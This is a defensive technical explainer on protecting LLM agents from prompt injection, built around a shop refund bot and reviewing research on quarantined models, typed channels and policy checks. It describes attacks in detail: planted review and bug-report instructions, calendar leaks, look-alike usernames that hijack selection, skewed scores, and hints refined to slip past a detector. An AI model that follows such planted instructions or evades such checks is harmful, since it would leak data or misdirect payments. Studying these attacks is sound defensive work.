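The model can use the grammar to look up the status of order 5512. It cannot write a command that deletes or changes an order, because no rule produces one. The grammar allows 30,000 different queries, a capacity of about 15 bits. In effect, it is one of the templated actions that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention, a query prepared in advance with gaps for the model to fill.

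Read-only access can still do harm, because nearly all of the 10,000 order numbers belong to other customers and the grammar doesn't check who sent the email. The shop's code has to check that the order belongs to the customer, using their login and not anything the model wrote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise recommend that a customer service bot be unable to access another user's data during a session.

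A grammar that allows every SELECT query is harder to defend, because in some databases such a query can call a function that changes data, and a badly built one can tie up the server. It is safer to run the model's queries through a database account that can only read the tables it needs, so that the limit holds even if the grammar has a gap.

The results need as much care as the query. If they include customer reviews or old support tickets, showing them to the model brings untrusted content back in. One design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a database assistant therefore has ordinary code process the results, but the model can then no longer judge whether the data answer the question.

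### Requests that separate code carries out

The model can work without the power to carry out its own commands if it sends requests with typed fields to a separate program. That program holds the passwords and payment access and carries out or rejects each request, as the shop's payment code already does.

*Trident*, which its developers tested on simulated tasks, shows why the source of each field's value matters. In its main example, a user asks an assistant to deal with a caterer's email and pay the invoice. An attacker has added a line to the email saying that the caterer's bank details have changed. The model that reads the email may report which of three approved vendors sent it, a choice that carries about 1.6 bits of information. The account number then comes from the company's own record of that vendor, so the false bank details cannot enter the payment. The amount comes from the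 email because no trusted record contains it, so the policy caps it at $5,000.

Jacob and colleagues make the same substitution in a bug-fixing agent. Instead of a long string, the agent passes on a file's position in a numbered list that the attacker didn't write, and ordinary code looks up the file's path. The shop can omit the account field entirely by sending every refund to the card used to pay for the order.

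A cap on each payment does not limit the total, so *Trident*'s policy for the caterer allows a single payment and withdraws the permission once that payment succeeds. At the shop, 50 fraudulent emails about 50 real orders could cost €5,000 under a cap of €100 per refund. The payment code therefore also needs a daily limit, and it has to track the day's refunds itself because a schema checks only one record at a time.

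## Reading untrusted content through a typed channel

The payment code needs those caps because one model both reads a stranger's email and picks the values that lead to a payment. A schema on that model limits what an attacker can make it do, but the attacker can still choose any action the schema allows, and the application will carry it out.

Two agents that Jacob and colleagues built without defences show how much harm valid choices can do. One shopped on a test website, where the model that browsed the site could only click buttons such as "next page" and "buy now". The researchers planted an instruction in a product review to steer it towards a different product. The attack needed only permitted clicks, such as going back and buying something else, and it succeeded 31.7% of the time. The other agent arranged meetings by email and had even fewer actions. It could reply in the model's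 own words, or end the exchange and book the meeting. A hostile correspondent got private calendar entries out of its replies in 63 of 100 attempts.

In a stronger design, a quarantined model reads the untrusted content but cannot act, and a separate privileged model chooses the actions without ever reading that content. The protection depends on what the quarantined model can pass to the privileged one.

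### Hidden variables

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed passing almost nothing. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, stores whatever the quarantined model writes in a variable, and the privileged model learns only the variable's name. Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks an assistant to summarise the latest complaint and add it to the returns log. The privileged model would issue three commands, one at a time:

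```
VAR1 = fetch_latest_email()
VAR2 = quarantined_model("Summarise this complaint", VAR1)
add_to_log("Latest complaint: ", VAR2)
```

The controller runs each command and replaces each variable with the text it stands for. A prompt injection in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a command, because the model that issues the commands never receives the email or the summary.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. A manipulated summary could still persuade the member of staff to paste private data into a website.

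Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) built a fuller version in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*. Their trusted agent receives labels such as #DATA0 in place of untrusted text. It can send a label to an untrusted agent and ask for, say, the date and location of an event, but the answers come back as two new labels, so even structured answers stay hidden from the trusted agent. The system alerts the user before a hidden value enters an operation that the untrusted agent could not have performed itself. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. No attack succeeded, and the system completed 55.67% of tasks securely, compared with 27.84% for an ordinary agent.

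A hidden value can still do harm when the application uses it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which a quarantined model with access to private notes drafts a reply to an email. An injection makes the model copy the notes into the reply, and the privileged model's plan sends it, so the attacker obtains the notes without adding a command. If the system tags the notes as private and tracks the tag, a monitor can block this reply, but it would also block a legitimate one, because both are computed from the notes. Where the task allows, a simpler precaution is to keep private data out of the quarantined model's input.

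Hidden variables also rule out many useful tasks. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions completes it whatever the data contain. Summarising three emails and sending the summary to a colleague is data-independent. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails requests a meeting is data-dependent, and an agent that can't see any part of the emails can't decide whether to create the event. In AgentDojo, 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks are data-dependent, but the share exceeds 40% for both banking and messaging. Most customer service is closer to banking and messaging, since the shop needs to know what a complaint is about to decide how to handle it.

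### Letting typed answers through

Willison's proposal already contained a narrow exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can confirm that the output is exactly one of them and then pass it on. A typed channel extends this exception to numbers, yes/no values and dates, which can't hold a written command:

```
untrusted email
   -> quarantined model (reads, cannot act)
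   -> typed record, checked by ordinary code
   -> privileged model or code (acts, never sees the email)
```

The typed channel also changes which fields the shop should ask for. The model that reads the email no longer decides whether a person reviews the refund, and reports only what the customer claims:

```
{
  "request": "refund",
  "order_number": 5512,
  "reported_fault": "damaged on arrival"
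}
```

The privileged side combines this record with the shop's own data. It looks up the kettle's price, checks that the order belongs to the sender, and counts the customer's refunds this year. It then chooses between a refund, a replacement, a request for a photograph and a referral to staff.

An attacker who takes over the quarantined model can make it report that order 5512 arrived damaged. But any customer can make the same false claim in an email, so the injection gains the attacker almost nothing. This holds only if the quarantined model reads one sender's text per call and has no secrets in its input. If it read ten customers' emails together, one email could change what it reported about the other nine.

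If the shop can write its refund policy as rules, the privileged side can be ordinary code instead of a model. Code can apply the rules to the record at lower cost and with no risk of injection. A second model is worth adding when the decision takes judgement, for example if it depends on staff notes about earlier complaints.

### Three agents with typed fields

Jacob and colleagues tested the typed channel on three agents that could not have worked with hidden variables alone. The table gives the results from the September 2025 version of their paper, then titled *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*. The first figure in each pair is for the undefended agent.

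| Agent | What the privileged model receives | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Median of two scores, and the number of reviews | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar | A list of time slots | 90% → 91% | 63% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | A file's number and a list of line numbers | 49.7% → 14.6% | 94.3% → 0% |

Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed. The researchers measured it without attacks, except for the defended bug-fixing agent, whose bug reports contained the planted instruction. The zeros follow from the design, because the privileged model never receives the attacker's text, and the tests confirmed them.

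The shopping agent worked through 500 requests on WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers generated some with GPT-4o, the model that also ran the agent. In the defended version, a separate quarantined call scores each review for support and relevance, and code takes the median of each score. If four honest reviews score a product 7, 8, 8 and 9 and a hostile one forces a 0, the median is still 8, but the average falls to 6.4. The median protects the result only while most of the reviews are honest, which the researchers consider realistic. Both versions have low utility because the benchmark is difficult, and they differ by three requests out of 500.

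For the calendar agent, the researchers generated calendars for 200 people and paired them up to arrange 100 meetings. Each private event contained a secret code, and an attack counted as successful if the code appeared in any email the agent sent. The defended version uses three models. A quarantined model reads the correspondence and returns the suggested times, each from a fixed set of one-hour slots, and a free-text description of the meeting that goes into a hidden variable. The privileged model compares the times with the calendar and decides whether to book or propose alternatives. A third model writes the emails from the user's original instruction and the newly proposed times, without seeing the rest of the calendar. Because the quarantined model has no access to the calendar, it cannot leak private events even if an attacker takes full control of it.

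The calendar design has a weakness that a test with one meeting per pair could not reveal. When the agent books a meeting, code copies the hidden description into the calendar, which the privileged model reads. On a later run, the model may therefore read a stranger's text from a source the agent treats as trusted. *SPA* addresses this problem, using the example of an invoice that an agent stores on Monday and pays on Tuesday. It keeps the original security label on every stored result and shows later planning steps only a description of what the result is. A developer who builds the calendar agent needs something similar, or should at least hide the meeting descriptions whenever the privileged model reads the calendar.

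The bug-fixing agent repairs software from reports that anyone can submit. Its quarantined model reads the report and a read-only copy of the code, then returns the file's number and the faulty lines. Ordinary code validates this record. The privileged model, which doesn't see the report, inspects the code around those lines, writes a repair and runs the project's tests. The planted attack told the agent to create an unrelated file, and the undefended version nearly always did so.

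This was the only agent of the three to lose utility, with a drop of 35.1 percentage points. A shopping agent needs to know whether the reviews are good, and a scheduling agent needs to know which times suit. Both answers fit into a few numbers or slots with little loss. A bug report explains what went wrong and what should have happened instead, but the file and line numbers only identify where to look. If line 240 of a program rounds a price down, the agent can't tell from the location whether the code should round up, keep the fraction or report an error. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to this missing context.

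A developer can often predict such a loss before building anything by trying to list every answer the privileged side might need. The list takes a few minutes to write for the refund request, but it could never be complete for a bug report. The researchers also acknowledge that a suitable set of fields can be hard to find, and that types don't protect against misinformation. For example, a flood of false posts about a company could still mislead an agent that trades its shares.

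### Questions about a masked web page

For all three agents, the developer chose the fields in advance. A browsing agent visits pages its developer has never seen, so the system built by Nikolić and colleagues lets the agent choose its questions as it goes. The system covers each untrusted region with a placeholder that labels its contents, for example as the third customer review, and leaves the menus, buttons and layout visible to the agent.

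To learn something about a hidden region, the agent names the placeholder, asks a question in ordinary language and specifies the type of answer. Numbers need a minimum and a maximum, and fixed choices need a list of at most ten options. The agent may ask at most five questions about each region per task, and its instructions forbid it from using repeated questions to spell out hidden text letter by letter. The quarantined model writes a few sentences of reasoning before its answer. The system discards this reasoning and passes on the answer only if it parses as the requested type, so it enforces the types without constrained decoding.

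The researchers built ten websites, including a bank, a forum and a job board, and set ten tasks on each. Half of the 100 tasks required information from the hidden regions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as agents, masking preserved utility on both halves. The median task cost rose to 1.05 to 1.84 times that of the undefended agent. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page.

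Those 100 tasks contained no attacks. The researchers tested security separately, on a copy of the software-development site GitLab, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent. They planted attacks with 12 different goals. They had strengthened these attacks because the originals no longer worked on recent models. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against the undefended agent, 8% against an agent with a warning in its prompt, and 0% against the masked version.

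This result assumes that the site's owner is honest and that every region strangers can write in is labelled correctly. When the researchers wrongly marked one kind of region, the descriptions of reported issues, as trusted, the attack success rate rose from zero to 6%, about the same as with the warning alone. Labelling by hand took 15 to 30 rules for each of the three real sites they tried. They also had a model write the rules from the structure of each page, with the text removed so that nothing written there could influence it. The model missed no groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, but it missed 5.8% of them on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Attackers can write to the agent directly through any missed group, so automatic labels reduce the risk but don't support the guarantee.

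The shop has an easier job than a browsing agent because it already knows which database fields customers filled in. It still needs to label all of them, since a delivery note or a customer's display name can hold an instruction as easily as an email body can.

### Policy checks and the AgentDojo results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, the planner that labels data by trust and secrecy, on the 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in AgentDojo. FIDES hides a value in a variable only if showing it would lower the trust level of the conversation. It can then query a quarantined model about the variable or read the contents directly. When policy checks are on, FIDES blocks any action whose inputs break that action's rules.

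The table counts successful injections with GPT-4o as the model, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

| Planner | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 |
| Hidden variables only | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

FIDES stopped every injection when it ran with suitable policies. When it ran without them, 21 attacks succeeded despite the quarantined model and hidden variables, because the planner could still open a variable and read the attacker's text. An application with two models loses its guarantee against injection if the privileged model can read the raw text on request.

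The added machinery makes an agent less capable even when no policy blocks its actions. With policy checks off, FIDES had a task completion rate 23.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's when both ran on GPT-4o, and 6.3 points lower when both ran on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to query the quarantined model when it should have, while o1 handled these steps better. Both models are old, and a current one would probably show a smaller drop.

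With policy checks on, FIDES usually does better than an ordinary agent, because the checks severely restrict the ordinary agent once it reads anything untrusted. On GPT-4o, FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks against 37.5% for the ordinary agent, and 47.6% of messaging tasks against 20.0%. In travel, where the policy allowed many actions even after the agent had read untrusted text, the ordinary agent did better, with 73% against 41%. The tested version did not enforce typed answers, so these figures are evidence only for hidden variables and policy checks.

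Stricter designs lose more utility. In *SPA*, the planner writes the complete plan before any tool runs and never receives the tools' results. Checks then reject any plan that would let untrusted data drive an important action. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but turning the checks on cut utility from 53.0% to 29.0%, because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) similarly reports that enabling policy checks halved utility on the banking tasks for CaMeL, a two-model system from Google DeepMind that turns the user's request into a program.

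A typed channel recovers some of these tasks by deliberately relaxing the isolation. *The LLMbda Calculus* warns that such relaxations are hard to audit. If every answer from the quarantined model goes through one short function that checks its type and range, a reviewer can see in one place everything that may cross. Exceptions that programmers add elsewhere over time, such as an error message that quotes the original email, are easy to overlook.

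### Typed retrieval

The same design suits applications that retrieve documents, where an instruction in any one document can otherwise affect the whole answer. In typed retrieval, the application makes a separate quarantined call for each document, containing only the question and that document. Each call returns a short record in the same format, and the privileged side bases its decision on these records.

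Suppose a shop employee asks whether the kettle works on a 110-volt supply, and the search returns five documents. A separate quarantined call reads each document and returns whether it is relevant, along with one of three answers: "works", "does not work" or "not stated". Code then adds the document's source from the shop's own records.

| Document | Source, added by code | Relevant? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
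| 1 | Manufacturer's manual | Yes | Does not work |
| 2 | Reply written by staff | Yes | Does not work |
| 3 | Customer review | No | Not stated |
| 4 | Customer review | Yes | Works |
| 5 | Customer review with a planted instruction | Yes | Works |

The instruction in document 5 can change that document's row but not the other four. Nikolić and colleagues rely on the same separation when an agent asks about many reviews or comments, and Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent implements it.

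Even with isolation, the shop needs a rule for combining the rows. A simple vote here would tie, two against two. The shop should let the manual outrank the reviews and send the question to a person if the trusted sources disagree or don't mention voltage. The source column must come from the database, because a quarantined model that judged the source from the text would mislabel a review that claimed to be the manual. An attacker can also skew votes and medians in retrieval. The search favours documents that resemble the question, so someone who posts six reviews about voltage may fill all five places in the results.

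The application can now use a template to answer that, according to the manual, the kettle does not work on 110 volts, with a link to document 1. No model needs to write free text from the retrieved documents.

This approach works for questions whose possible answers the developer can list, such as whether a product is compatible, which of three return policies applies, or when a guarantee expires. Instructions for descaling a kettle, however, are a series of steps that won't fit in a short record. For questions like this, the quarantined calls can score each document's relevance, and code can display the best passage exactly as stored. The shop should display only passages from its own staff or the manufacturer this way, since the customer will read whatever the passage says. An attacker may still be able to influence which passage ranks first.

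Typed retrieval doesn't suit questions that require combining several long documents into an argument. For these questions, the developer has to accept free text from a model that has read untrusted content, and protect the reader by other means.

### Short hints for long tasks

Bug fixing is an extreme case of work that needs more than typed answers, because the agent discovers what it needs to know as it goes along. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the channel for such tasks by replacing the types with short free text. An Explore Agent reads everything, including the untrusted bug report, but can't act. The actions are left to a Safe Agent, which can't read the report. At each step the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters about what to do next.

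The hints can be short because the two agents already have most of the same information. If the Safe Agent has opened the right file but missed the rounding error, the Explore Agent only needs to send a hint that prices should round up. It doesn't have to summarise the whole report in advance, unlike the quarantined model in the typed design.

On 232 bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, with GPT-5.2 as the model, the design cost no utility:

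| Agent | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two models, no communication | 0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

The levels in the table can be compared with each other but not with the typed bug-fixing agent's, because that agent was tested on a different set of bug reports. The privileged model fixed nothing without a channel, and a channel carrying 100 characters at a time was enough to restore the performance it had lost.

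The security argument for hints is weaker than the one for types, because a 100-character hint can carry hundreds of bits and can easily hold a command. Hu and colleagues rely on the observation that only long injections succeed against the strongest current models. They also remind the model that hints are untrusted and use a second model to block suspicious hints. This was enough in their main tests, which used fixed attack texts.

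The researchers then attacked their own system harder, using an automated search to refine hints that might persuade the Safe Agent to do something harmful. An instruction in the bug report told the Explore Agent to copy such a hint word for word. The Explore Agent did so every time, which supports the usual assumption that whoever writes the untrusted text controls the model that reads it. At least one malicious hint passed the detector in 57 of the 232 cases, and the Safe Agent eventually carried out the harmful action in 11 (4.7% of all cases). When the researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, no attack succeeded, so the earlier successes appear to be partly due to chance.

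In tests with hint limits from 50 to 200 characters, allowing longer hints helped the Safe Agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more likely to succeed. At the lower limits, the system cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

Results on other tasks were mostly good but uneven. On AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 200 characters, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent, and its attack success rate was 0.1%. CaMeL completed 30.9% in the same comparison, though the researchers had reduced its retries to save money. Despite Twin Agent's higher average, its utility on messaging tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. On a set of finance and customer-management tasks, 3.3% of attacks still succeeded.

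Whether an attack success rate of a few per cent is acceptable depends on how often an attacker can try and what a success is worth. If each attempt independently has a 4.7% chance of success, someone who sends the shop 50 hostile emails has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once, and each success could mean a payment. The shop has no reason to accept that risk, because its decisions fit into a few typed fields. Hints make more sense for a coding agent that works on a disposable copy of the software, if a programmer reads every change before it reaches the real one.

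## Outputs that fit the schema and are wrong

A typed channel keeps untrusted text away from the model that acts, but the schema checks only the form and range of each value, so a valid record can still be false. A record that gives the fault as "damaged on arrival" is valid even if the kettle arrived intact. So is a record in which the model copied 5521 when the customer wrote 5512.

Records that fit the schema often contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a passage of text, a question and a schema, and compared every value in their records with a reference answer. The median model fitted the schema 97.5% of the time, but the share of correct values ranged from 69.3% for the weakest model to 83.0% for the best. GPT-5.4 almost never broke the schema, yet fewer than half of its records had every value right. The real error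 rates are somewhat lower because the marking was strict. For example, "United States" was marked wrong where the reference answer was "American".

A manual check had similar results. Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026), in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, compared 100 records that GPT-5-nano had extracted from web pages with the pages themselves. All the records fitted their schemas, but the checkers changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%) and edited 77 of the records. They worked from the model's drafts, which would tend to make them miss errors. However, GPT-5-nano is a small and dated model, and many of the schemas were far more complicated than the shop's.

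Schema enforcement does little to prevent wrong values that fit the schema. When Singh and colleagues turned it on for three models processing meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

None of these tests involved an attacker. Someone can also cause a wrong value in the record deliberately, and that case needs separate treatment because a remedy for accidental errors may not help against deliberate ones.

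### Values an attacker chooses

Nikolić and colleagues call this a data-flow attack. The attacker can't give the agent new instructions, so he feeds it false values within the task it already has. Jacob and colleagues' guarantee for typed fields doesn't cover this attack.

An attacker can target a result that the agent combines from many inputs. In an example from Nikolić and colleagues, a product review contains an instruction to report every review of this product as positive and every review of its competitors as negative. If the application scores each review in a separate model call, the instruction can set only the score of the review that contains it, and the damage depends on how the code combines the scores.

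Suppose nine reviews give the kettle scores of 8, 8, 7, 9, 8, 7, 8, 9 and 8. The mean and the median are both 8. The table shows what happens to both as an attacker turns some of the 8s into 0s.

| Scores turned into 0 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 8 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0 |

The median falls to 0 only if five of the nine reviews are changed to 0. In practice the attacker would add reviews rather than alter existing ones. Adding eight fake zeros to the nine honest reviews would leave the median at 7, but adding ten would bring it down to 0. Ten fake reviews are easy to post, so the shop should count only reviews from customers who bought the kettle, which it can check in its own records.

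Taking the median also discards honest outliers. If one of nine buyers gives the kettle a 0 because it gave her an electric shock, the median is still 8, yet hers is the review the shop most needs to see. A separate yes/no field for safety problems would catch it if code sent every "yes" to a member of staff. An attacker could abuse that field, but would only waste a few minutes of staff time.

A skewed score is a nuisance if it leads a shopper to a mediocre kettle. It becomes more serious if the shop uses the scores to reorder stock automatically, because a supplier could then profit from the skewed score.

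The attacker can also flip a single true-or-false answer. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of asking whether an issue (a reported software problem) is marked as critical. They argue that changing the answer from false to true typically makes the agent less useful without breaching security, unless the attacker has a further goal that depends on that answer. That seems right for a false alarm, but in the shop's original schema, changing the review field from true to false would release money. A developer therefore has to consider, for each field, what would happen if the sender of the email chose its value.

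### Acting on the wrong item

Nikolić and colleagues worried most about selection hijacking, which can happen when the agent has to pick one item from a list that strangers helped write. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker on GitLab who could set any answer from the quarantined model. Two of the results were security problems, but most only wasted the agent's effort, for example by reporting that an action had failed so that the agent tried again.

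In one attack, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the masked project names, so it goes down the list, asks whether each one is "dotfiles", and acts on the first "yes". An attacker's project can trigger a false "yes", and the agent then invites the colleague to that project. In the other, the user wants to give the account stefan01 developer access. The attacker has registered an account such as stefan_i_am_the_right_person, which appears in the same search, and the agent adds that account instead.

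These attacks are hard to carry out because the attacker has to guess the task and the agent's search term in advance, then fit a working injection into a username. The researchers assumed that the last step would succeed but did not demonstrate it. An email gives an attacker much more room for an injection. Suppose an employee of the shop asks an assistant to refund the customer who complained about a cracked kettle lid. The assistant asks whether each recent email is that complaint. Another kettle buyer has sent an email with hidden text that produces a "yes". The assistant then refunds the wrong person, even though every answer is valid, the action is permitted and the payment is below the cap.

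Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking every candidate in a separate, parallel call and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering. The attacker can add a second "yes", but he can't change the genuine email's answer to "no" because his text is never in that call. The defence fails if the genuine email isn't on the list or the model misreads it, because the attacker's email is then the only match. The attacker can also plant false matches just to delay the work.

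When the user has given an exact name or number, ordinary code can make the comparison instead of a model. The code can check whether a masked username is identical to "stefan01" and return yes or no, and a username written to persuade a model has no effect on it. The shop can also ask staff for an order number and check it the same way.

### Answers the schema forces

Developers cause some honest errors themselves, by writing a schema that has no correct option for some inputs. The shop's list of categories ends with "other". Suppose the developer had left that option out, and 100 of the next 1,000 emails were job applications, press enquiries and messages meant for a different shop. At least 100 of the service's records would be wrong, however good the model, but all 1,000 would be valid, so a dashboard that counted schema failures would show none.

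Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a short proof of when a constraint can do this kind of harm. They hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and compare the probability of the correct answer y* with and without enforcement:

```
P_constrained(y*) = P(y*) / Z*   if the schema allows y*
P_constrained(y*) = 0            if it does not
```

Z* is the product of the Z values from each masking step in generating y*. It can't exceed 1, so if the schema allows the correct answer, enforcement either raises its probability or leaves it unchanged. In the earlier refund decision, enforcement raised the probability of "approve" but reduced the probability of the sentence beginning "I can't tell" to zero, even if that sentence was the right answer.

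*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often models invent an answer when the input doesn't support one. Thirteen models saw a social media post with its like and reply counts (12,400 and 870) but none of the replies' text, and had to describe how people were reacting. They answered in prose, in a form where every field had an "insufficient evidence" or empty option, and in a form with required fields and no such option. The table gives the share of answers in which the model invented a reaction.

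| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine small open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's prose answers acknowledged that it lacked the information to answer, but it made up a reaction every time the form required one. Haiku and Opus did well on the last form mostly by writing an explanation in prose instead of filling it in. They could do this because the prompt requested the form but nothing enforced it. Usman also tested five of the open-weight models with enforcement that made such a refusal impossible, and they invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials.

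A second test was closer to the shop's work. The models received support tickets with details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 still filled in the required sentiment field in all 20 trials, with values such as "frustrated". It never invented a quotation from the customer, because the quotation field took free text and the model could write that no quote was available.

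Replacing free text with fixed choices for security also removes the place where a model could have expressed uncertainty. The developer has to add an option for it, such as "unsure".

The study is small, with one author, synthetic inputs and mostly 20 to 40 trials for each result. Newer models may behave better. Behaviour also varied by task, so a developer can't infer from one task how a model will behave on another. None of the three Claude models invented anything on the tickets, although Sonnet had invented a crowd's reaction nine times out of ten on another task.

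A required number of list items has a similar effect. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave eight open-weight models real documents that contained fewer items than the schema required. For an email with a single request, the schema set a minimum of three items, and the model returned the request, the sentence after it, and "Thanks, Alan". Across the study, stating a minimum in the schema without enforcing it raised the share of lists that were too long from 34.5% to 55.4%. The study did not include hosted models from the big closed providers.

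Their results also bear on retries. Some libraries respond to an invalid record by sending the validation error back to the model and asking again. For one model, this raised the share of padded lists from 10.0% to 69.0%, because a short but truthful list fails validation and a padded one passes. When the document lacks the required information, a retry can make the model more likely to invent it, so the shop should pass the email to a person.

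### An option to abstain

The obvious remedy is to add "cannot tell" to every fixed choice, allow other fields to be empty, and drop minimum lengths for lists. In the table above, GPT-5.5 invented every answer before these changes and none after them. The changes helped the small open-weight models much less. In roughly 200 trials with enforcement, those models never used the option to abstain for the crowd's sentiment, its themes or its quoted reaction, though they used it 12 times for how controversial the post was, so they were able to produce it. Barali and Paudel found that permitting "N/A" under an enforced minimum length cut the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%.

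An instruction in the prompt is not a reliable substitute for relaxing the schema. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment, but for four of them the instruction made no difference once the schema required a value. Barali and Paudel added a line to the prompt allowing fewer items than the schema's minimum. This removed the padding effect on average, but it also led the models to miss more of the genuine items.

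Some models overuse an "Unknown" option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added this option to true/false and multiple-choice questions, and models chose it under 1% of the time in some settings and over 40% in others. After also testing synonyms and random words in place of "Unknown", the paper attributes the rise to the presence of an extra option rather than to real uncertainty.

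The developer therefore has to measure both errors on real emails. Suppose the model picks the option for 80 of the shop's 100 misfits and for 5% of the 900 ordinary emails. Staff would receive 125 emails, 45 of them unnecessarily, and 20 misfits would still go to the wrong place. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a misrouted email harms the shop compared with a few minutes of staff time.

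How the code handles a missing value matters as much as the option. *ExtractBench* distinguishes a field that the model left empty on purpose from one that is absent, and a missed value from an invented one. If the model misses an order number, someone at the shop writes back to ask for it, but an invented number may belong to another customer. Filling gaps with defaults removes this distinction. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of structured output from images, prompts models to fill a missing required string with "#" and a missing fixed choice with the first value on the list, unless the schema supplies a default. "#" is easy to recognise as filler, but the first value on the shop's list is "refund", so a developer who adopted this rule couldn't tell a refund request from a blank email.

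Letting the model abstain does not protect against manipulation, because an attacker who controls the model won't make it answer "cannot tell" unless he wants to overload the staff.

### Checks against the text and the records

Code can also run a source check after the model has produced a value, to confirm that the value occurs in the original text. An order number that appears nowhere in the email would fail. This catches invented values, which may be the smaller problem. About half of the extra entries that Barali and Paudel found would pass this check, because the models had copied real text that didn't answer the question. They also cite an audit of extraction from security reports, in which an estimated 65.6% of the false entries were correct strings from the wrong context and only 1.2% had no support in the report.

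If the customer mentions the kettle in order 5512 and a toaster she is happy with in order 5498, both order numbers pass a source check. The developer can reduce this risk by also asking the model for the product and having code confirm that the order contains it. A source check does not protect against an attacker who wrote the source text.

A database check is stronger because the sender can't edit the evidence. Looking up the order and its price would stop a €900 refund for the kettle, whether the model misread the email or followed instructions in it. But the check is limited to what the shop has recorded, which won't include whether the lid was cracked. For that, the shop can ask for a photograph, wait until the kettle comes back, or accept some false claims on cheap items.

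### Asking a person to confirm

For larger refunds, the shop may want someone to approve each payment. This helps only if that person checks the record, and a tidy record may make them less likely to check. Singh and colleagues argue that errors in JSON fields are harder to catch than errors in prose because the correct format makes them look authoritative. In one of their examples, a meeting transcript gave a product's target age as 15 to 35 and a model recorded 25 to 35. The argument is plausible, but they didn't test it on people. No experiment seems to compare directly how carefully people check a structured record and the same content in prose.

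The nearest evidence is indirect, since it does not concern plain records. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants clicked fewer links and searched the web less when the display attached the AI's uncertainty to the relations within an answer, although they agreed with the AI no more often. The paper warns that structured displays may lead people to rely on the AI's own account of its uncertainty instead of checking elsewhere. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, cites an earlier finding that even experts could trust wrong answers too much when helpful-looking diagrams accompanied them. Both results are reasons not to assume that a neat layout makes people more careful.

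The evidence on what to show the person is better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people use AI answers. Citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, but explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, so telling staff that the model confuses order numbers when an email mentions two is probably more useful than a general warning. According to the review, few of the studies measured whether people checked the answers, and most measured only whether people relied on them.

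Two user studies fit this pattern. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers using the full document, the most relevant passages, or a language model's explanation, and they trusted the AI most when they had the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that showing evidence beside a fact-checking system's output could get people to engage with sources substantially more than the usual links did. People in these studies were judging answers, not approving payments, so the results are only a rough guide.

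For the shop, they suggest a screen that shows the customer's sentence about the lid and the order from the database next to the amount, without a model's paragraph on why the refund is justified. Code should fetch the sentence and the order. The screen also has to show what the application is about to do, which may differ from what the user asked for. If the agent on GitLab asked its user to confirm adding "stefan01", the user would say yes, and the agent would add the attacker instead. The user might notice the error if the agent displayed the name of the account it was about to add.

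Human approval works best when there are few decisions to review. A clerk who confirms hundreds of small refunds a day will probably stop reading them, so the shop might pay routine claims below €20 automatically and have the clerk review the rest.

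## What the constraint costs in accuracy, delay and money

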